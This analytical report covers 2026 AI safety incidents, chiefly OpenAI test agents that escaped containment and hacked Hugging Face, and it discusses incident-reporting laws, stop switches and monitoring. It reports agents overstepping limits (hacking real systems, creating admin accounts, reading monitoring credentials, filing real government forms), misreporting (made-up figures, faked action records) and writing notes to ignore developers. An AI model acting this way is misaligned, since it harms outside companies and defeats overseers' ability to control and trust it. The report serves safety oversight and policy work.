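On 5 September, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports. According to SiliconANGLE, the company added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment (behavior that departs from what a model's developers or users intended) during training, testing and use. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case did not fit neatly into the European Union's reporting categories either. But the lack of a standard did not prevent OpenAI from telling the wiki's moderator.

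OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, 12 days after the researchers' report. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders.

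These deadlines shorten the time from flagging a case to publication. They would have helped in late May only if the team that saw the message board had realized it was worth flagging.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents alongside the framework. In one, a model that could not find the earnings data it needed searched for other people's exposed credentials and then made up the figures. In another, an unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers' messages. In a third, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

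Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, while OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice the oldest one, and more than ten months passed before the public heard of it.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The timing suggests that the publicity may have led developers to look harder for such incidents or to disclose them more readily.

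The UK AI Security Institute had evidence of both the behavior and the abilities behind it. OpenAI's technical report links to an Institute post about frontier models cheating in evaluations. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) also cited Institute tests in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI took the incident as a sign that these abilities carried over to real systems.

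### How long each delay lasted

The late May sighting has no exact date, so intervals that use it are approximate. Timing for the break-in at Hugging Face starts on 11 July, when the agents first extracted data from its servers.

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note to first sighting | 12 May to about 26 May | about 14 days | OpenAI staff |
| First sighting to the alarm that stopped the tests | about 26 May to 19 July | about 54 days | OpenAI |
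| Monitoring alert to that alarm | 27 June to 19 July | 22 days | OpenAI |
| Break-in to OpenAI's alarm | 11 to 19 July | 8 days | OpenAI |
| Alarm to the first tests stopping | 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | OpenAI |
| Alarm to shutdown of the last known version of the research model | 19 to 29 July | 10 days | OpenAI |
| Break-in to first public notice | 11 to 16 July | 5 days | Hugging Face |
| Break-in to OpenAI's disclosure | 11 to 21 July | 10 days | OpenAI |
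| First wiki posts to cleanup | 24 May to 2 June | 9 days | Wiki moderator |
| First wiki posts to public report | 24 May to 4 September | 103 days | Outside researchers |

Published accounts differ on how long the wiki activity lasted. TechSpot reported about six weeks, and an earlier Fortune (2026) article reported roughly two months. The posts on DseWiki span 39 days, or 52 counting from 11 May, when agents made test edits on another wiki page.

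### Poor monitoring, misaligned models or a near miss?

Many security experts said basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI partly agrees. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were weak controls and models that had improved faster than expected.

OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that claim benefits from hindsight because the company has expanded its monitoring in response to the incident. An alert also might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June, understood what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

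The case for blaming the models is also strong. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the research model's training runs, and that serious cases of unauthorized communication also became more common. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board, while others refused to take part.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan in July that the models had followed the goal they were given and showed no sign of trying to mislead their users. But METR later found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully faked parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI replies that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and that there was little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

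In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products. This is encouraging for customers, but less reassuring about tests in which developers deliberately remove those protections.

A third view, that this was a near miss that OpenAI handled fairly well, fits the company's response after 19 July but understates the harm done that month. OpenAI told the victim within about a day and the public within two, and it let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for working together. But agents had already got into a real company and taken private data. "Near miss" better describes the events of May and June, when the agents had done little harm outside OpenAI and stopping them would have taken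 little effort.

Misaligned models best explain why the attack happened, but the delay came from how people responded to the warning signs, which they noticed within about two weeks. A better-behaved model would not have fixed that response.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company also shut down the research model, restricted access to its weights and tightened limits on what test environments could reach.

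OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Of the changes, this one best addresses the delay. If the rule had existed on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe, the test should have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

The company also delayed the release of Astra, its next major model. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced its most powerful model to date on the day the wiki report came out, nine days after the technical report.

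Critics objected that OpenAI was still deciding for itself what to reveal. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether that showed a need for mandatory rules. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, which studies AI systems, said AI should meet the standards of other high-risk scientific research. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face hack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

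## Which lessons apply to new kinds of AI failure?

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs well before the company acted on them, as several officials had with viruses in the 1980s. Six lessons from the older case concern moving from noticing a problem to acting on it. All six are somewhat relevant to AI, but there is a serious objection to each, and some lessons are weaker because AI models differ from worms.

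### Permit controlled experiments

When administrators at USC banned Cohen's tests, they stopped the one person who had asked for permission and left their computer as vulnerable as before. AI developers and governments mostly accept the need to test for dangerous capabilities. The UK government tests whether models can copy themselves, and OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack.

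ExploitGym is also the best argument against the lesson, because it was a permitted experiment that ended in a break-in at another company. Cohen carried out each infection by hand, and his virus did only what he had written, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task when the intended way fails. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

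These cases call for better controls rather than a ban. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies advise developers to use each test computer only once where they can, to limit agents to an approved list of network addresses, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Developers should also attack their own controls before relying on them. The managers of the Univac 1108 took a similar approach in 1984 when they gave Cohen a machine with no other users.

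If researchers isolate an agent from the internet, they can't see what it would do with access. But it matters who is affected when an experiment goes wrong. At Xerox, the researchers' own colleagues had to restart their computers, whereas Hugging Face was an outside company that had not agreed to take part.

### Build the stop switch first

Shoch and Hupp could stop their runaway worm because they had written a stop command into it before the accident. OpenAI was less prepared in July 2026 and took hours to begin stopping its tests.

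OpenAI is now developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff do not respond quickly. The three agencies also recommend drills, which seem worthwhile because much of the trouble during the Morris worm came from having to do things nobody had practiced, such as reaching the right person when email was down.

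A stop command is useless if the program can't receive it or can interfere with it. The Xerox command had no effect on the crashed Altos. At OpenAI, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and the agents had also read credentials for the company's monitoring tool. They could have taken control of a stop switch on the same systems too, so the switch needs to be somewhere the agents can't reach. A developer can't stop a copy of a freely available model running on somebody else's computer.

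The switch also needs a rule about when to use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could have asked for the test to stop, but they advised that this wasn't necessary.

### Investigate near misses

The Xerox accident did no lasting harm, but the researchers still worked out a likely cause and changed their worms. OpenAI's staff had a similar opportunity in late May, and California's reporting law did not require them to tell anyone what they had seen.

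That law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

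The definition of such an incident is narrow. New York has a similar one, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
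- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet their threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the governor for vetoing his earlier, broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). IBM similarly changed its stance on viruses after Cascade infected its own site.

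New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. They must report once they have good reason to believe one has happened, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois has also passed a law that requires reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

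Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to report serious incidents on the timetable in the AI Act. BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two of the deadlines. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the code doesn't settle which incidents count as serious. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

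| Rules | Deadline | Main omissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Near misses and most incidents without death or injury | Counsel Stack; GovAI |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Near misses and most incidents without death or injury | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
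| EU | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Independent investigation and routine sharing of lessons | BCLP; GovAI |

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI told the public a day after it linked its models to the break-in, well within New York's 72 hours. Which events the law covers matters much more. If California's law had covered the sighting on about 26 May, a report would have been due 15 days later, on about 10 June, a month before the break-in.

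Deadlines don't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have opened channels for developers to report control incidents and near misses. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that get around its operator's limits. A near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The definition of a control incident excludes actions that result from an attacker's prompt injection, so a text worm spreading between agents would count as a cybersecurity incident instead. Separating the causes this way is sensible, as long as reports of control incidents and cybersecurity incidents both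 reach people who compare them.

Hoefer also raises the main objection to reporting, which is that a candid account of what failed and what the engineers knew would help anyone suing the company. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice.

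States also protect companies by keeping the reports confidential. People can't get California's through a public records request, and even legislators may get versions with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027. New York will do the same from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but it leaves everyone else, like PC users in 1988, unable to check their own experience against other people's.

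Public incident databases fill a little of this gap. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that includes the Hugging Face break-in. The entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, classes the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure, and its summary and classification are labeled "AI generated". The classification could matter because in the EU, disruption of critical infrastructure can mean a reporting deadline of two days instead of five. It is debatable whether a website for sharing AI models qualifies as critical infrastructure.

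A list of known incidents also can't show how common they are. Kephart and White solved this problem for viruses by counting infections in a fixed group of PCs. Developers could do the same by publishing the number of control incidents per million agent runs and how they looked for them.

### Give warnings to someone who can act

CERT could tell people about a flaw but could not make a vendor fix it. California's Office of Emergency Services is in a similar position. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the office has no clear power to make companies change their behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law.

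New York went a little further by giving a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write additional rules. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But they apply to offenses such as failing to report or breaking the company's own published safety plan, and a developer can run a dangerous test without doing either.

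In October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

Outside assessors can pass on warnings that a company might prefer to keep to itself. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

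However, Anthropic can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Anthropic said it required the redactions to avoid releasing information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

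Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the people it assesses (as METR itself partly acknowledges), and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Gyges is right that this comparison is weak, because a bank supervisor answers to a government that can penalize the bank, while METR can only publish. Publishing is still useful, because METR's staff can report an early warning that the company has overlooked or played down. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

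Giving the recipient more power increases the harm that acting on a bad warning could do. A regulator who believed the estimates in the Michelangelo scare could have ordered businesses to switch off millions of healthy computers. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may get stuck with rules that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Ziosi and colleagues favor laws like California's because they produce evidence for later decisions. Officials could also have modest powers now, such as demanding logs or pausing a single test for a few days, since a mistaken pause that short would do little harm.

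### Don't rely on detection alone

Cohen proved that no virus detector can be right about every program, and AI monitors also make mistakes. OpenAI concluded from the break-in that developers should never assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several overlapping, independent controls.

Suppose an agent gets past each of two barriers in 10 out of 100 attempts. If the barriers are independent, it gets past both in 1 attempt out of 100. If both depend on the same software, one flaw may defeat both, and the agent could get past both in as many as 10 attempts out of 100. OpenAI's internal software store was a shared weakness of this kind.

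A barrier can limit the damage from a failure even if nobody foresaw the cause. A test computer with no route to the internet can't send the police a false tip, whatever the model's reason for trying. Barriers can still miss failures their designers didn't imagine, and detection is the only defense against those. But Anthropic took two months to find the Philadelphia tip, so a barrier may have to hold for a long time before anyone detects a failure.

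### Reward people who fix things

Researchers published dozens of papers on buffer overflows while vendors kept shipping software that contained them. A researcher could get a publication out of finding a flaw, but vendors gained very little by fixing it.

Traditional repair worked reasonably well in 2026. OpenAI reported the first flaw in its software store to the manufacturer, JFrog, on 6 July, two days after the store crashed. But OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests a day later, and agents soon found another way out. The three agencies now advise developers to check and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. GovAI would go further and require developers to plan repairs, with someone checking that they happen.

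A reward for fixing problems could go to the same companies that caused them. A company can also announce a fix that nobody outside can check. Both problems are smaller if the reward depends on an outsider confirming the fix. The reward might be permission to resume a paused test, which would cost the public no money.

People who find problems also need support. LawAI notes that California's penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the level at which the law treats it as a large developer.

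### Where the comparison fails

Programmers could translate the Morris worm back into readable code and point to the rule that kept extra copies running. Nobody can yet read a model's behavior from its weights in this way. The weights are billions of numbers, none of which is an instruction to look for other people's passwords. Developers therefore have to run a model to learn what it does, and they learn only about the situations they test.

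Repairs differ for the same reason. Once a site had installed Berkeley's patch for sendmail, the worm could not get in through sendmail again. Retraining a model or giving it better instructions makes bad behavior less likely but does not eliminate it. The difference is smaller for break-ins, because agents that attack computers still need ordinary software flaws, which people can patch. Investigators also now have an advantage, because agents often write out their reasoning. METR could read why agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas Cornell's investigators had to infer Morris's intentions from his files.

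A handful of companies build the most advanced models, so they are easier to reach than the owners of 60,000 Internet hosts were. But these companies also hold most of the evidence, issue many of the warnings and sell the product. When Anthropic warns about AI worms, readers have to allow for its interests, as they did when McAfee warned about Michelangelo. Independent experts are also scarce. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. The report discloses these moves, and none of them was improper.

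Freely available models weaken the advantage of having few developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that these models and the agents people build from them urgently need independent incident reporting, and cites the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built on a freely available model. California encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but does not require it.

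AI also changes faster than the institutions that monitor it. Claude's success rate on Palisade's replication test, for instance, rose more than tenfold in nine months. An annual summary of incidents may describe models that companies have already replaced. Microsoft took 13 years to change its priorities after the Morris worm, and a similar delay would span many generations of models.

### How to look for a failure nobody has seen

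Nobody could have searched a computer for viruses in Cohen's sense before he defined them. But people can notice that something is odd before they know what it is. Students at Lehigh saw a file with the wrong date, and programmers at Berkeley saw an unusual load on a machine.

In open-ended red teaming, testers attack a system without a fixed list of attacks. For example, they might try to make an email agent do something its owner would object to. OpenAI's automated attacker found self-replicating prompt injections through this kind of trial and error. OpenAI also plans audits for kinds of misbehavior that its existing tests miss. But testers tend to look where they expect trouble. ExploitGym, for example, measured whether agents could exploit the flaws they were given, but the trouble came from what the agents did to everything around the test.

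Developers can also search their logs for behavior they can't explain:

1. They record what agents normally do in a given task, including which files and services they use.
2. They flag departures, such as an agent writing notes to a store that it should only download from.
3. Someone finds an explanation for each departure.
4. Anything still unexplained stays open and goes to a person who can stop the test.

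This works on the same principle as the checksum in the NSA's 1987 essay, which shows that a program has changed but doesn't identify the virus responsible. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training of the models involved. It could have done such a review earlier, although by the time it did, it knew what to look for. Such reviews depend on developers keeping logs. The European Commission warns that the signs leading up to an incident are often scattered and easily lost, and GovAI wants rules about which data developers must keep.

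Outsiders can look for traces that a company has missed, as researchers did when they identified the messages on the German wiki. Two proposals would help someone like the wiki's moderator, who could not tell whose agents had written the messages. The three agencies advise developers to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Outsiders can't see what happens on a private network, so they would have missed OpenAI's internal message board.

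Finally, a developer can agree in advance on which behaviors will trigger a response. OpenAI is drawing up a list that includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. These triggers depend on what the agent did, so they work even if nobody understands why the agent did it. OpenAI is also adding tripwires that rely on deception. One common form is a fake password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use it sets off an alarm.

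### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A precaution pays for itself when

p × L × s > C

Here p is the chance of the failure in a year, L is the loss if it happens, s is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent, and C is what the precaution costs per year.

Suppose a developer is considering a monitoring system that costs $300,000 a year. The developer estimates that its agents have a 2 percent chance each year of committing a serious break-in, that a break-in would cause a $50 million loss, and that the system would prevent 40 percent of that loss. The expected saving is 0.02 × $50 million × 0.4, or $400,000 a year, so the system is worth buying.

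Nobody really knows p for a failure that has never happened, but the developer can calculate the value at which the system breaks even, which is $300,000 ÷ ($50 million × 0.4), or 1.5 percent. The developer then only has to decide whether the chance is above or below that figure. This is easy for cheap precautions. Reading old logs might cost $5,000 and prevent just 4 percent of the loss, but it would still be worth doing if the chance of a break-in were more than one in 400.

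False alarms can make the monitoring system cost more than it saves. If it raises 20 a year and each one stops work worth $10,000, the total cost rises to $500,000. With a 2 percent chance of a break-in each year, staff would also deal with about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and they would probably start ignoring them. Ignoring half of all alarms would reduce the lost work but also halve the damage prevented.

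| Case | Expected saving per year | Cost per year | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| 20 false alarms at $10,000 each | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
| 20 false alarms at $10,000 each, with half of all alarms ignored | $200,000 | $400,000 | No |
| 20 false alarms at $2,000 each | $400,000 | $340,000 | Yes |

The last case shows why short pauses are valuable. A developer that can check an alarm in half an hour and restart the work with little loss can tolerate many more false alarms than one that has to shut down for a day.

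The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the developer would bear only $10 million of the $50 million loss, and the companies its agents broke into would bear the rest, the developer's expected saving is $80,000 a year. It would turn down the $300,000 system even with no false alarms, although the expected saving for the developer and those companies combined is $400,000 a year.
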